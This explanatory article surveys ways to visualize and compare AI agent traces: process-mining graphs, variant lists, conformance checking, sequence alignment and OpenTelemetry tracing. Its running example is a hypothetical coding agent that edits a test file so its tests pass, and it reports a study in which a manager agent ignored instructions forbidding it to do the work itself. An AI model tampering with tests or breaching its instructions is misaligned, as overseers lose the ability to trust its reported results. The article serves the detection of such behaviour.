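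Like the tree, these searches depend on the event types, so they can't separate run B from a run that tampered with the tests in its first edit. But EventFlow can also turn an attribute into an event, as the asthma researchers did when they marked the "new" prescriptions. A reviewer could relabel every edit to a test file as X. Run A would then be R S R E T X T P, and the run that tampered in its first edit would be R S R X T P and have its own branch. Legitimate edits to test files would also be labeled X.

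## What do process-mining flow diagrams show, and when do they mislead?

Process mining started with business records such as purchase orders and invoices. Its software usually draws the reconstructed process as a flow diagram. Eckhard, Wittges and Rinderle-Ma reviewed 33 papers on visualization in this field and found that the directly-follows graph was the most common type. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, van der Aalst (2019) counts more than 30 commercial products that start from this graph, and warns their users about it.

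The software's input is an event log. Each event needs a case, an activity (the process miners' term for event type) and a timestamp. Other data, such as a cost or an employee's name, is optional. A log of run A could therefore record step 6 as "run A, E, 87 seconds" and leave out which file the agent edited.

### Building the graph

A directly-follows graph has one node for each event type. An arrow leads from one type to another if the second ever comes immediately after the first in the same case, and the number on the arrow is how often that happened. To build the graph, a program goes through each run, takes every pair of neighbouring events and adds one to the count for that pair. For the 100 runs, this gives six arrows:

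| Arrow | From the 98 runs like B | From the 2 runs like A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → S | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| S → R | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| R → E | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| E → T | 98 | 4 | 102 |
| T → E | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| T → P | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The nodes have counts too: 200 for R, 102 each for E and T, and 100 each for S and P. Most programs also add start and end nodes.

This graph is smaller than LifeFlow's tree of nine bars, and it shows rare events better. Two runs like A in a set of 100,000 would be invisible in the tree, but an unfiltered graph would still have an arrow from T to E. Montana, Resinas and Villa-Uriol (2025) make the same point in *Addressing Directly-Follows Graphs limitations with visualization of event sequences*, although most of their paper is about the graph's faults.

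### Paths that no run took

The main fault is that the graph records only which events directly follow each other. A reader can follow the arrows from R to E to T to P, which would be a run without a search, but no such run exists. The path appears because every agent read one file before its search and another after it, and both reads share a node. Half of the events that follow a read are edits, so a reader who treated the graph's counts as probabilities would expect about half the runs to skip the search.

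The counts also don't show how events are spread over the runs. Suppose we replace the two runs like A with one more run like B and one run with three edits, R S R E T E T E T P. The graph and every count on it stay the same. The 2 on the arrow from T to E could come from two agents that each retried once, or from one agent that retried twice.

Montana and colleagues found a real example of this in an Italian police force's records of 150,370 traffic fines. In a graph of 170 of these cases, arrows run both ways between "payment" and "add penalty", as if drivers paid, received another penalty and paid again. A timeline of the same cases showed that some drivers made several payments but received only one penalty. The payment node also has an arrow to itself, which shows that one payment can follow another but not whether a driver made three in a row or eight.

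### What a filter removes

Graphs of real processes are often much more crowded. *Interacting with Large Process Data* (Shurkhovetskyy, Schumacher and Koytek, 2024) shows part of a map from Celonis, a commercial tool, that has too many events and connections to be useful until the analyst modifies it. The usual remedy is to hide whatever is rare. Van der Aalst describes thresholds for variants, event types and arrows. A variant is a distinct order of event types, together with all the cases that share it, so the 100 runs have two variants.

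Setting each threshold to 5% of the runs has a different effect:

- **Arrows.** The filter removes the arrow from T to E, which is the only one that reveals a second edit. A careful reader might still notice that the graph has 102 edits but only 100 arrivals at E. However, the way commercial tools filter can produce such mismatches anyway, so few readers would investigate.
- **Variants.** The filter removes both runs like A before it draws anything. Every arrow then has a count of 98, and the numbers add up perfectly.
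- **Event types.** Nothing changes, because every type occurs at least 100 times.

For someone looking for misconduct, the variant filter is the worst of the three because it removes the unusual cases, which van der Aalst says probably cause most performance and compliance problems. He still calls the filter "quite harmless", since users know that the result covers only the frequent variants.

Hiding an event type can also make the remaining numbers wrong. Van der Aalst illustrates this with an invented log of 1,000 cases. In half of them, *a* leads to *b* after one day, and *b* leads to *c* after another day. In the other half, *a* leads directly to *c* after ten days. If an analyst hides *b*, the graph should show that *c* follows *a* 1,000 times, after six days on average. But most commercial tools only delete the node and its arrows, without recounting the pairs. Their graph shows 500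 transitions with an average of ten days, so half the cases seem never to reach *c*.

Analysts could check for such effects by comparing the graph before and after filtering. But Di Ciccio, Soffer and colleagues point out that each filter replaces the whole graph, so analysts have to take screenshots or rely on memory.

### Parallel steps that look like loops

Van der Aalst simulated 10,000 cases of a simple process to test what happens when steps have no fixed order. A customer sends a request, three independent branches of work run at the same time, and then someone archives the case. The process has only seven activities, but because the branches can interleave in many ways, the log had 1,159 variants. Nearly every node in the graph had an arrow to nearly every other. Credit-card payment and bank transfer appeared to be in a loop with request confirmation, although none of these activities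 happened more than once in any case.

He then removed as many arrows as the software allowed. Two commercial tools, Disco and Celonis, produced different graphs from the same log, and both were wrong. They also reported an average of 1.5 days from request to confirmation, when the true average was 3.5 days. The tools counted only the 2,530 cases in which the confirmation was the next event after the request, and these were the quick ones.

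Three other algorithms recovered the original process from the same log, so the data wasn't the problem. These algorithms used notations that can show that steps happen in parallel. One of these notations is the Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as steps occur.

Some agents also run several tools at once. If an agent starts a search and a file read together, the search will appear first in the log in some runs and the read will appear first in others. The graph then has arrows in both directions between S and R, as does the graph of our 100 runs, where the agents actually read, searched and read again.

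### Variant lists

A variant list avoids most of these problems because it shows whole sequences. It has one row per variant, usually with the most common at the top:

| Variant | Runs |
|---|---|
| R S R E T P | 98 |
| R S R E T E T P | 2 |

The list contains only paths that occurred, and the reader can count the repairs in each row. Unlike the graph, it also distinguishes our set from the one with a single agent that tried three times.

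The weakness of a variant list is its length. For van der Aalst's simulated log of 10,000 cases, the list would have 1,159 rows, and the top row would cover only 96 cases. Agents that take dozens of steps could easily produce a different variant in every run, and the list would then need one row per run. *Defining and visualizing process execution variants from partially ordered event data*, by Schuster, Zerbato and colleagues, addresses one cause of this by defining variants for logs in which some events overlap and have no strict order.

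### Checking runs against a model

Neither the graph nor the list shows what an agent was allowed to do. To find that out, an analyst has to compare the runs with a reference model, a step process miners call conformance checking.

One simple measure is replay fitness, as Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) define it in *Automata from Agent Traces*:

fitness = k / T

T is the number of events in the run, and k is the number the model accepts as the program follows the run through it. The table gives the fitness of three runs under three models when the program stops counting at the first event the model doesn't accept. In the last model, an edit to a test file has its own type, X.

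| Model | Run A | Same order as A, but an honest second repair | Tampering in the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of all 100 runs | 8/8 | 8/8 | 6/6 |
| Graph after the 5% arrow filter | 5/8 | 5/8 | 6/6 |
| Written model: repeated repairs allowed, X forbidden | 5/8 | 8/8 | 3/6 |

Only the written model separates the bad runs from the honest one. A model derived from all the runs accepts everything the agents did, including the tampering, and filtering out its rare paths treats rare behaviour as wrong. Conformance checking therefore needs a model of permitted behaviour, and somebody has to decide what is permitted for the task. The written model here would be wrong for a task that asked the agent to add tests.

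Cho and colleagues' results support this. They built directly-follows graphs from twelve public sets of agent traces, without separating successful runs from failed ones. New runs from the same sources had an average fitness of at least 0.997, but fitness predicted which runs had failed no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one.

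### Which diagrams people read best

Van der Linden, Willemsen and colleagues, in *A Comparative User Study on Control‐Flow Visualizations of Event Log Data*, tested seven types of diagram with 48 participants. Besides the directly-follows graph and the Petri net, they included:

- BPMN diagrams, a standard notation for business processes
- process trees, which build a process from nested blocks
- variant timelines, which draw each variant as a row
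- icicle plots, which show sequences with a shared beginning as nested rectangles, much as LifeFlow does
- Sankey diagrams, in which the width of a band shows how many cases flow from one step to the next

Only the directly-follows graph, the variant timeline and the Sankey diagram did significantly better than other diagrams on any of the tasks. The graph did better than most of the others when participants identified the most frequent activity. This makes sense if each node shows its own count, as in van der Aalst's graphs. In our example, the reader sees 200 at R, whereas with the variant list they have to count the reads in each row, multiply by that row's number of runs and add the results.

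The graph also did well when participants looked for loops of three consecutive events, which surprised the researchers, though the task was still hard to get right. A loop in the graph may not be a loop in any single case, as the traffic fines show, so anyone who finds one still has to check the individual cases.

Despite these results, participants did not prefer the graph. Van der Linden and colleagues found that understanding affected both preference and correctness, and participants who didn't understand the graph liked it even less. This explains part of the dislike, but the graph was unpopular more generally. These findings suggest that users of a trace viewer may need a short explanation of what the arrows count, and that asking them which diagram they like is a poor way to choose one.

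*Visual Identification and Comparison of Higher Order Properties in State Transition Sequences* (Mertz, Reynolds-Ringer and Kohlhammer, 2026) focuses on higher-order properties, which it defines as those that extend beyond the immediate neighbours of one state. For example, whether an agent edited, tested, edited and tested again within one run is a higher-order property, while whether an edit ever immediately follows a test depends only on neighbouring states.

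They compared sequence diagrams with node-link diagrams, which include the directly-follows graph. Their node-link diagrams used curved links (splines), one of several adaptations that make longer patterns easier to see but neighbours less clear. Across five perception tasks, people still did better with the sequence diagrams on higher-order properties, as the researchers had predicted. The study used static diagrams and small, synthetic data because it was meant to represent what someone sees after filtering. It therefore provides little evidence about finding those few sequences among thousands.

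Together, the two studies support showing a graph and a list of sequences side by side. *Interactive Strategies for Coordinated Exploration of Timeline and Directly-Follows Graph Visualizations* (Montana, Resinas and Villa-Uriol, 2026) proposes linking the two views, so that a user who finds a suspicious loop in the graph can look it up in the timeline.

### Turning agent traces into logs

Mining an agent's trace requires giving each event a type. A tool call's name can serve as its type, but conversation messages have no names. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has a language model read all the conversations, write a shared list of activities such as "request confirmation", and label every turn, so that different wordings of the same request share a node. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) instead groups model calls by system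 prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.

In our example, labeling test-file edits as type X would add a node to the graph between one test run and the next. That node would have two visits.

### What researchers found in agent runs

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator program 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the work to two others, one that broke the formula into steps and one that calculated. They defined each event type as a pairing of agent and tool, so "manager adds" and "calculator adds" had separate nodes.

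One rare path in the graph led to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. The reason was in the logs, which showed that the model had sometimes added parentheses around part of the formula.

The second finding appeared in most runs. The manager did the arithmetic itself, although its instructions prohibited it from calling tools. A frequency filter would have kept this behaviour and might have removed the harmless parentheses. The researchers noticed the breach because they compared the diagram with the agents' assigned roles, which is conformance checking by eye. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools reduced the problem, and stricter wording in its instructions then stopped it.

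Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs a developer needs to see a rare branch. The chance that a branch with true frequency p never appears in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a developer needs more than 298 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a 1% branch at least once. Only runs that reach the branching point count towards that total. Of their 290 runs, 122 reached the branching point they examined, so they would have needed about 418 more runs. By the same formula, if agents behave like run A 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 100 runs will include no such run.

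In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of methods on a simulated coffee shop with four agents. Eighteen business practitioners placed orders, generating 371 cases, some with failures the researchers had induced. Conformance checking showed that the order agent had left out the step that calculates the total. The variant display showed that for similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4.

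Seventy-eight percent of the practitioners chose the variants when asked which information was most valuable, compared with 50% for the agents' performance and 44% for compliance. But Vu and colleagues measured only perceived usefulness, not whether the practitioners could find the failures. Nearly all the researchers work only for SAP, which sells process-mining software.

The graph was most useful to Cho and colleagues as a source of statistics. Their graphs were small, with 7 to 43 nodes, because agents choose from a limited set of tools. For each run, they calculated how often it visited each node, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred and how surprising its steps were. A program trained on these features predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simpler statistics such as length.

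The average surprise of a run is:

surprise = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(next event | current event)

The probability p comes from the counts on the arrows. An edit follows a test run in 2 of 102 cases, so that step contributes 5.7 bits. Without the small correction that Cho and colleagues apply for unseen steps, run A averages 0.96 bits per event and run B averages 0.34. Run A clearly stands out, but only because it repeats E T, and a genuine second repair would repeat it too.

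Their program also drops any arrow that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of a node. It would keep the arrow for our two runs like A, but would drop it if there were only one such run.

Cho and colleagues also tried to catch failing SWE-agent runs early, using a rule that detects repetitive behaviour. The rule fired after about a third of the run on average, but it did slightly worse than flagging every run. It scored 0.904 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. Ranking the runs by graph features measured at about the same point worked somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66.

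These statistics rank runs, but a reviewer still has to open one and find out what happened. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes a tool for this. The tool draws a coding agent's run as a graph divided into problem-solving phases, and users can select a node to read the agent's thoughts, its action and the result. For large collections of runs, it summarises the movement between phases in Sankey-style diagrams. With run A, such a graph could lead a reviewer to the second edit, and the node's text would show that the agent had changed the test file.

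## How can two runs or two groups of runs be compared?

A reviewer who suspects that something is wrong with a run can often learn more by comparing it with one that went well. There are three basic ways to draw the comparison. In a side-by-side layout, each run keeps its own picture. In an overlay, the runs share one picture and one set of axes. In the third layout, explicit encoding, the program works out the difference and draws that. Here are runs A and B in each layout:

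```
Side by side    A   R S R E T E T P
                B   R S R E T P

Overlaid            R S R E T E T P
                              P

Difference                    E T
```

In the overlay, run A's second edit collides with run B's report, because each is the sixth step of its run.

*Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers that used these layouts, including 15 with quantitative user studies. Side-by-side layouts were the most common. They leave the original pictures unchanged, but the reader has to look back and forth, remember one picture while studying the other, and work out which parts correspond, so small differences are easy to miss. An overlay puts corresponding parts close together, which makes small differences stand out, but the marks can cover each other. With explicit encoding, the reader doesn't have to compare anything mentally but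 sees only the difference someone chose to compute. For example, a reader who sees only "E T" can't tell what the agent did before or after.

No single layout was best across the user studies. For example, people were good at finding the largest difference between two bar charts when an animation switched from one to the other, but animating network diagrams led to confusion and mistakes. Combinations often did well. When two network diagrams overlapped, highlighting their shared or unique parts worked better than a single layout, with few exceptions.

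One way to compare two runs is to stack their sequences, leave gaps so that matching steps share a column, and highlight the steps that have no match. Programmers know this layout from tools that compare two versions of a file. Sentinel events match too few steps for this layout, so the program needs an alignment algorithm.

### Edit distance and global alignment

The edit distance between two sequences, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Deleting one E and one T turns run A into run B, so their distance is 2. The distance measures how much the runs differ but does not show where.

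To find out where, a program can use global alignment, which matches two sequences from end to end and inserts a gap where one has a step that the other lacks. The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm finds the alignment with the highest score. Ruddle, Bernard and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Alignment on People's Ability to Judge Event Sequence Similarity*, gave each match 1 point, each mismatch −1 and each gap −2. The algorithm fills in a grid, where F(i, j) is the best score for aligning the first i steps of one run with the first j steps of the other. Each cell takes the largest of three values:

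- F(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the two steps have the same type, or F(i−1, j−1) − 1 if they don't
- F(i−1, j) − 2, which puts a gap opposite the step from the first run
- F(i, j−1) − 2, which puts a gap opposite the step from the second run

The grid starts at F(0, 0) = 0, and its last cell holds the best score for the two whole runs. The program then traces back through the choices that led to that score. Runs A and B have six matches and two gaps, so their score is 6 − 4 = 2. But three alignments reach that score:

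```
Run A              R S R E T E T P

Run B, option 1    R S R E T - - P
Run B, option 2    R S R - - E T P
Run B, option 3    R S R E - - T P
```

Option 1 marks the second edit and test as extra, which leads the reader to the tampering. Option 2 marks the honest first attempt as extra. It also pairs the edit to the test file with run B's genuine fix, as if the agents had done the same thing. Option 3 marks the failed test and the edit to the test file as extra, and these are arguably the two steps the reader most needs to see.

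Some versions of the algorithm add an extra penalty for opening a new gap, but that wouldn't break this tie, because every option has a single gap two steps long. The result therefore depends on the program's arbitrary rule for breaking ties. A program that traces back from the end and picks a match over a gap whenever they tie would choose option 2, the most misleading of the three.

More specific event types reduce the number of tied alignments. If edits to test files have their own type, X, option 2 pairs X with E and its score falls to 0, leaving options 1 and 3. If failed and passing tests also have different types, only option 3 remains. A viewer could also show when several alignments have the same score.

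### Testing whether alignment helps people

Ruddle and colleagues compared three ways of lining up sequences in an experiment with 42 students and staff from their own institutions. One group saw sequences that all started at the left edge. A second saw local alignment, which shifts whole sequences sideways to line up the longest matching stretch. The third saw global alignment, with gaps.

On each screen, participants saw a target sequence of six coloured events and two other sequences, and clicked the one that was more similar to the target. The researchers generated the targets at random and made the other sequences by deleting, inserting or substituting events. The correct and wrong choices were either one and two edits from the target, respectively, or two and four. The target had either two or six event types. Combining these options with nine combinations of edits gave 36 conditions.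 Participants did nine practice trials and then judged every condition five times, making 180 judgments each.

By the last two rounds, participants had stopped getting faster, so the researchers used those rounds to measure trained performance:

| Layout | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Global alignment | 98% |
| Left-justified | 95% |
| Local alignment | 93% |

Only the difference between global and local alignment was statistically significant, so global alignment's lead over left-justified sequences could be due to chance. Ruddle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that global alignment is more accurate than both.

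The global group did equally well with small and large edit distances, while the other groups made more mistakes when the distances were small. Many of those mistakes were probably due to the layout. In 62% of the local group's errors, the wrong choice had at least as many events lined up with the target as the correct choice did. In 47% of the left-justified group's errors, both choices had the same number of events lined up with the target. People seem to have judged similarity partly by how many colours matched in the same column, which doesn't always agree with edit distance.

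Response time depended mainly on the sequences. People took longer with six event types than with two, and usually longer with larger edit distances. They were faster with deletions and slower with substitutions. Typical times ranged from about 2.7 seconds, with two event types and deletions in both choices, to about 7.8 seconds, with six types and substitutions in both. The layout had no significant overall effect, though the global group was the slowest for every combination of edits.

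Ruddle and colleagues traced part of this slowness to mismatched events in the same column, and suggested penalising mismatches more heavily so that the algorithm uses gaps instead. If each gap scores −2, the penalty for a mismatch would have to exceed 4, because avoiding a mismatch takes two gaps, one in each sequence.

Six-event sequences may understate how much gaps help. Suppose another run is the same as run A except for one extra file read at the start. If both runs start at the left edge, only their first steps match, whereas a single gap makes all eight of run A's steps match. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one early insertion could misalign hundreds of steps. Ruddle and colleagues expect global alignment to be more useful for longer sequences, but they didn't test this. Long runs also bring problems that the experiment avoided, such as scrolling and repeated edit-test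 cycles that can be aligned in several equally good ways.

The task was also simpler than reviewing a run. Participants decided which sequence was more similar to a target, while a reviewer has to find a difference and decide whether it matters, often with more information than the event types provide. The experiment therefore offers some support for using gaps to compare the order of steps, but doesn't show whether people would notice a forbidden step.

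### Comparing two groups of runs

Comparing runs in pairs becomes impractical with a hundred runs on each side. The University of Wisconsin's *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* lists three strategies for large comparisons: scanning the items one after another, selecting a subset, and summarising them.

Suppose a developer rewrites the agent's instructions and runs the agent another 100 times. In the new set, 10 runs are like A and the other 90 are like B. Only 2 runs in the old set were like A.

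MatrixWave helps analysts compare visits to a website on two different days or by two groups of users. It draws a grid for each step of the visits, with a row for each page people came from and a column for each page they went to. The size of a cell's mark shows the amount of traffic, and its colour shows the difference between the two datasets. For the two sets of runs, the grid between steps 5 and 6 would have a large mark for T to P, which happened 98 times in the old set and 90 times in the new one. It would also have a small mark in the opposite colour for T to E, which happened 2 times in the old set and 10 times in the new one. In a laboratory study, people were more accurate with MatrixWave than with a Sankey diagram. But an extra step near the beginning of a run would move everything after it into later grids, so the tool would show differences that have little to do with how the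 agents worked.

Comparing flow diagrams of whole processes is also difficult. For *Visual Comparative Analysis of Process Variants* (2026), Salas-Urbano, Cabanillas and colleagues interviewed nine process-mining analysts and examined existing diagrams. They found that the diagrams offer little support for pursuing a specific goal, scale poorly and are inflexible. Their prototype lets analysts choose which similarities and differences to highlight. Ten students and experts assessed its usefulness and usability in workshops, so the results reflect how useful it seemed to them.

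CoCo, which compares two groups of event sequences, adds statistical tests to the pictures. Malik (2016), in *A Visual Analytics Approach to Comparing Cohorts of Event Sequences*, groups the possible measures into those for whole datasets, for individual records and for sequences of events. Sequence measures include how often events occur, how much time passes between them and what attributes they have. Some of these measures would give the following values for the two sets of runs, if the new runs of each kind have the same timing as the old ones:

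| Measure | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events per run | 6.04 | 6.20 |
| Runs that contain an edit | 100% | 100% |
| Runs in which an edit directly follows a test | 2% | 10% |
| Average time from the start of the first edit to the start of the first test | 39.6 s | 38.0 s |
| Runs with an edit to a test file | 2% | 10% |

The last row requires the log to store each edit's target.

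CoCo shows each result as a row with a bar that grows from the centre towards the group with the higher value. The bar's colour shows the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the groups really behave alike. Users can filter the results by p-value, type of measure or sequence length, and click one for more detail. Malik tried CoCo in ten case studies, in fields including medicine, education and web logs, but left interval events and comparisons of three or more groups for future work.

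### Why so many tests produce false positives

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.033 for the difference between 2 and 10 runs with a retry. Researchers often treat p-values below 0.05 as significant, so the difference looks convincing taken by itself.

However, CoCo's measures produce thousands of hypotheses to test, according to the University of Maryland's *Projects of Ben Shneiderman*. If there are no real differences between the groups and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in m tests is:

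1 − 0.95ᵐ

For 100 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. With 300 tests, about 15 false positives would be typical. The Šidák correction keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% by lowering the cut-off to 1 − 0.95^(1/m), where m is the number of tests. An exercise in the Carpentries Incubator's *Procedures for Multiple Comparisons* applies this to 8,793 tests, for which the cut-off is about 0.0000058. With 300 tests it is about 0.00017, far below the p-value of 0.033 for the retries. So after the correction, the fivefold rise in retries would not count as significant, even though in this example it comes with a fivefold rise in tampering.

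Corrections of this kind can also be too strict for event sequences, because the tests overlap. For instance, every run that contains E T E also contains E T, so a difference in one often comes with a difference in the other. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results a tool reports as significant. Malik lists false positives among CoCo's limitations.

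Agent developers can also collect more data, which doctors often can't. They can use the existing runs to find a few interesting differences, then test only those on new runs. If the developer had planned from the start to compare only the retries, no correction for multiple comparisons would be needed.

Testing can't make up for a poor choice of groups. Borland, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data*, warn that choosing groups interactively can change the distribution of other variables without the user noticing. They gave a medical tool a tree that tracks the groups a user creates and shows where this bias may have occurred. A reviewer of agent runs might compare runs that passed the tests with runs that failed, then find that the failed runs had harder tasks. Run A would be in the group that passed, so its misconduct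 would count as part of normal success.

### Matching runs by what they found out

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aligns repeated runs of the same task by the information the agents obtained. It calls each piece of information an information node, such as "extracted the database schema". This allows runs to be compared even when the agents reach the same result through different steps. For example, one agent may read a share price on a website, while another writes a script to fetch it. Matching by event type would treat these steps as unrelated.

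InconLens is designed for systems in which a central agent, the orchestrator, gives instructions to the others. It identifies the nodes in four steps:

1. It takes only the orchestrator's messages, since the other agents' logs contain a lot of low-level detail.
2. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares neighbouring messages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Where the similarity falls below a threshold, it starts a new segment.
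3. A language model summarises each segment, and the program groups similar summaries into candidate nodes.
4. The developer edits, merges, splits, adds or deletes nodes until the list suits the task.

A language model then judges whether each run reached each node and suggests which nodes depend on others. InconLens draws the result as a Sankey diagram. Green bands show successful transitions, red bands show failures, and orange bands show failures that the agents recovered from. Clicking a band shows the steps behind it, with one row per run, and an AI-written summary of common errors. From there, the developer can open the original logs. AgentTrails, another research prototype, joins several runs into one graph instead.

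In the case study, a developer compared five runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft. The task was to rebalance an investment portfolio, which required reading two files, looking up three share prices and an exchange rate, and writing and running a script. None of the runs completed the task, but they differed in which nodes they failed to reach. Some stalled because an agent couldn't find the files. Others got stuck in repeated web searches, while the more successful ones fetched the prices with a script. The logs showed that websites had eventually blocked the searching agent with a reCAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots. The developer suggested that the orchestrator should detect such dead ends and change its strategy sooner.

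This diagnosis is plausible, and a list of steps would not have matched the web searches with the scripts. But the developer was one of the five people whose needs had shaped the design of InconLens. The AI summary also included both the search loops and the switch to scripts before she examined the aligned steps. So the case study doesn't show how much the diagram contributed.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can wrongly mark a run as reaching or missing a node, and that common nodes are hard to find when runs take very different paths. The comparison also depends on how the nodes are worded. If runs A and B both reach a node called "the tests pass", the diagram shows two successes. A node called "the original tests pass" would separate them if the model applied it correctly, but a developer would need to think of that wording in advance.

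The researchers then interviewed five other people with experience of agent systems. In sessions of about 70 minutes, the participants used InconLens on the same portfolio task and then rated their workload as low, with averages between 2.2 and 2.8 on a seven-point scale. They liked the flow diagram and being able to move from an overview to the logs. One recalled previously spending hours comparing logs line by line.

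These interviews suggest that developers find the tool understandable and would like something similar. They don't show that it helps developers find more causes or find them faster, because nobody did the same tasks with ordinary logs. The participants also followed a set series of tasks, one for each stage of the diagnosis, on a case that another developer had already solved. A stronger test would give developers unfamiliar runs with known faults and compare how many of the faults they found with InconLens and with the logs alone.

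## Why do agent trace viewers look like software performance charts?

InconLens is a research prototype, whereas commercial trace viewers commonly draw an agent's run as a column of horizontal bars on a time axis, with each bar indented under the operation that called it. Engineers first used this chart, called a waterfall view, to find out why web services were slow. Many viewers now read data in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide for developers, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, a delay that the model, a slow tool or a retry loop could have caused. A waterfall view is well suited to finding the cause of such a delay, but less suited to run A, where the problem was what the agent changed, and the change took five seconds.

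### Following one request through many machines

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to trace delays. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, such as spelling, images and advertisements, each owned by a different team. An engineer could see that a search was slow but not which service was at fault, and even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong.

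Dapper records the work as spans. A span is a record of one timed operation. In Dapper this is usually a remote procedure call, in which one program asks another, often on a different machine, to do something. Besides a name, a start and an end, a span has up to three identifiers:

- The **trace identifier** is the same for every span that belongs to one request.
- The **span identifier** is the span's own.
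- The **parent identifier** is the span identifier of the operation that made the call. The first span, called the root, has none.

A program can use these identifiers to collect the spans of one request from many machines and rebuild the tree of calls. Dapper keeps the identifiers in a small container called the trace context so they can be passed along with the work. When one program calls another, Google's communication library sends the identifiers with the request. The second program adds its own times to the span and uses that span as the parent of any further calls it makes. If a program postpones some work, another library stores the context with that work.

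Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries, so most developers didn't have to change their code. The method failed where programs passed work along in unusual ways, and developers of 73 applications had to add some of the links by hand. A few programs communicated in other ways and left no spans. A gap in a trace can therefore mean either that nothing happened or that something happened but wasn't recorded.

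### Self time and the critical path

Sigelman and colleagues give the example of a server, A, that calls two others, B and C. B can answer immediately, but C needs results from D and E first. With invented times, the waterfall looks like this:

```
        0                   100 ms
A       ====================
  B      ====
  C      ==================
    D     ======
    E     ===============
```

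Indentation shows which server made each call, and position shows what ran at the same time. Dapper's view also lets the user collapse branches of the tree and divides each call into time on the server (green) and time on the network (blue).

C's bar is long mainly because C was waiting. Self time corrects for this by subtracting from a span's duration the time when at least one of its children was running. C lasted 90 ms, and its children were running for 75 ms of that, so its self time is 15 ms. Subtracting each child's full duration would give the wrong answer, because D and E overlapped and their durations add up to 105 ms.

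The critical path is the chain of work that determined when the request finished. You can find it by starting at the end of the root span and repeatedly asking which call the program was still waiting for. Here, A waited for C, and C waited for E. The self times along that path are 10, 15 and 75 ms, which add up to the full 100 ms. Speeding up E by 20 ms would shorten the whole request by 20 ms, but making B or D instantaneous would save nothing.

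One Google engineer wrote a small library that extracted critical paths from Dapper's traces. It showed that most unusually slow searches had run into network trouble somewhere along the critical path. The team that rebuilt Google's system for reviewing advertisements also used Dapper, to find calls that ran one after another unnecessarily. The team estimated that the whole rebuild cut delays by two orders of magnitude.

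### Recording only some of the requests

Tracing every request made Google's web search 16.3% slower in a test, while tracing one in 1,024 made no measurable difference. The first production version of Dapper therefore recorded about one request in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this is enough for a busy service, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. They were also introducing a scheme targeting a fixed number of traces per unit of time, so quiet services record a larger share of their requests.

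Dapper later discards some of the recorded data to save storage. It converts each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if the number is below a threshold. Every span in a trace has the same trace identifier, so Dapper keeps or discards the whole trace.

The case for sampling is much weaker when a reviewer is looking for rare misconduct. A system that recorded one run in 16 would have only a 12% chance of keeping at least one of the two runs like A in our set of 100. Sampling also saves little time for agents, because Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds to create and close a span, while a model call lasts seconds. A developer may still need to drop some traces to save storage, but could keep every trace temporarily and decide which to retain once each run has been scored.

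### The same spans for agents

The design of Google's Dapper influenced later tracing tools and standards, including OpenTelemetry. To extend this design to agents, the OpenTelemetry project wrote semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and their attributes. Without them, two developers could send data in the same format but use different names for a model call, and a viewer would have no reliable way to match them.

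OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define the three span types that matter most for a run like A:

| Span | Operation | Examples of recommended attributes | Opt-in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One invocation of an agent | Agent's name, model, token counts | Instructions and messages |
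| `chat` | One call to a model | Model, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions and messages |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name, identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

The `invoke_agent` span is normally the parent of the model-call and tool-call spans. Other span types cover operations such as searching a document store, planning, and running a workflow.

The names are not final. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, that their status is still "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each recent version, one of which renamed the model provider attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the old name would miss newer traces,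 so anyone who compares runs over several months needs to know which version each trace follows.

Reusing the tracing model was still a sensible choice. An agent that calls tools and launches other agents produces nested operations, much as a web service does. Companies that already monitor their software have systems that can store and draw spans. Developers can also instrument an agent once and send the data to more than one viewer. In the guide's example, three settings make Microsoft's VS Code Copilot send its traces to a free viewer.

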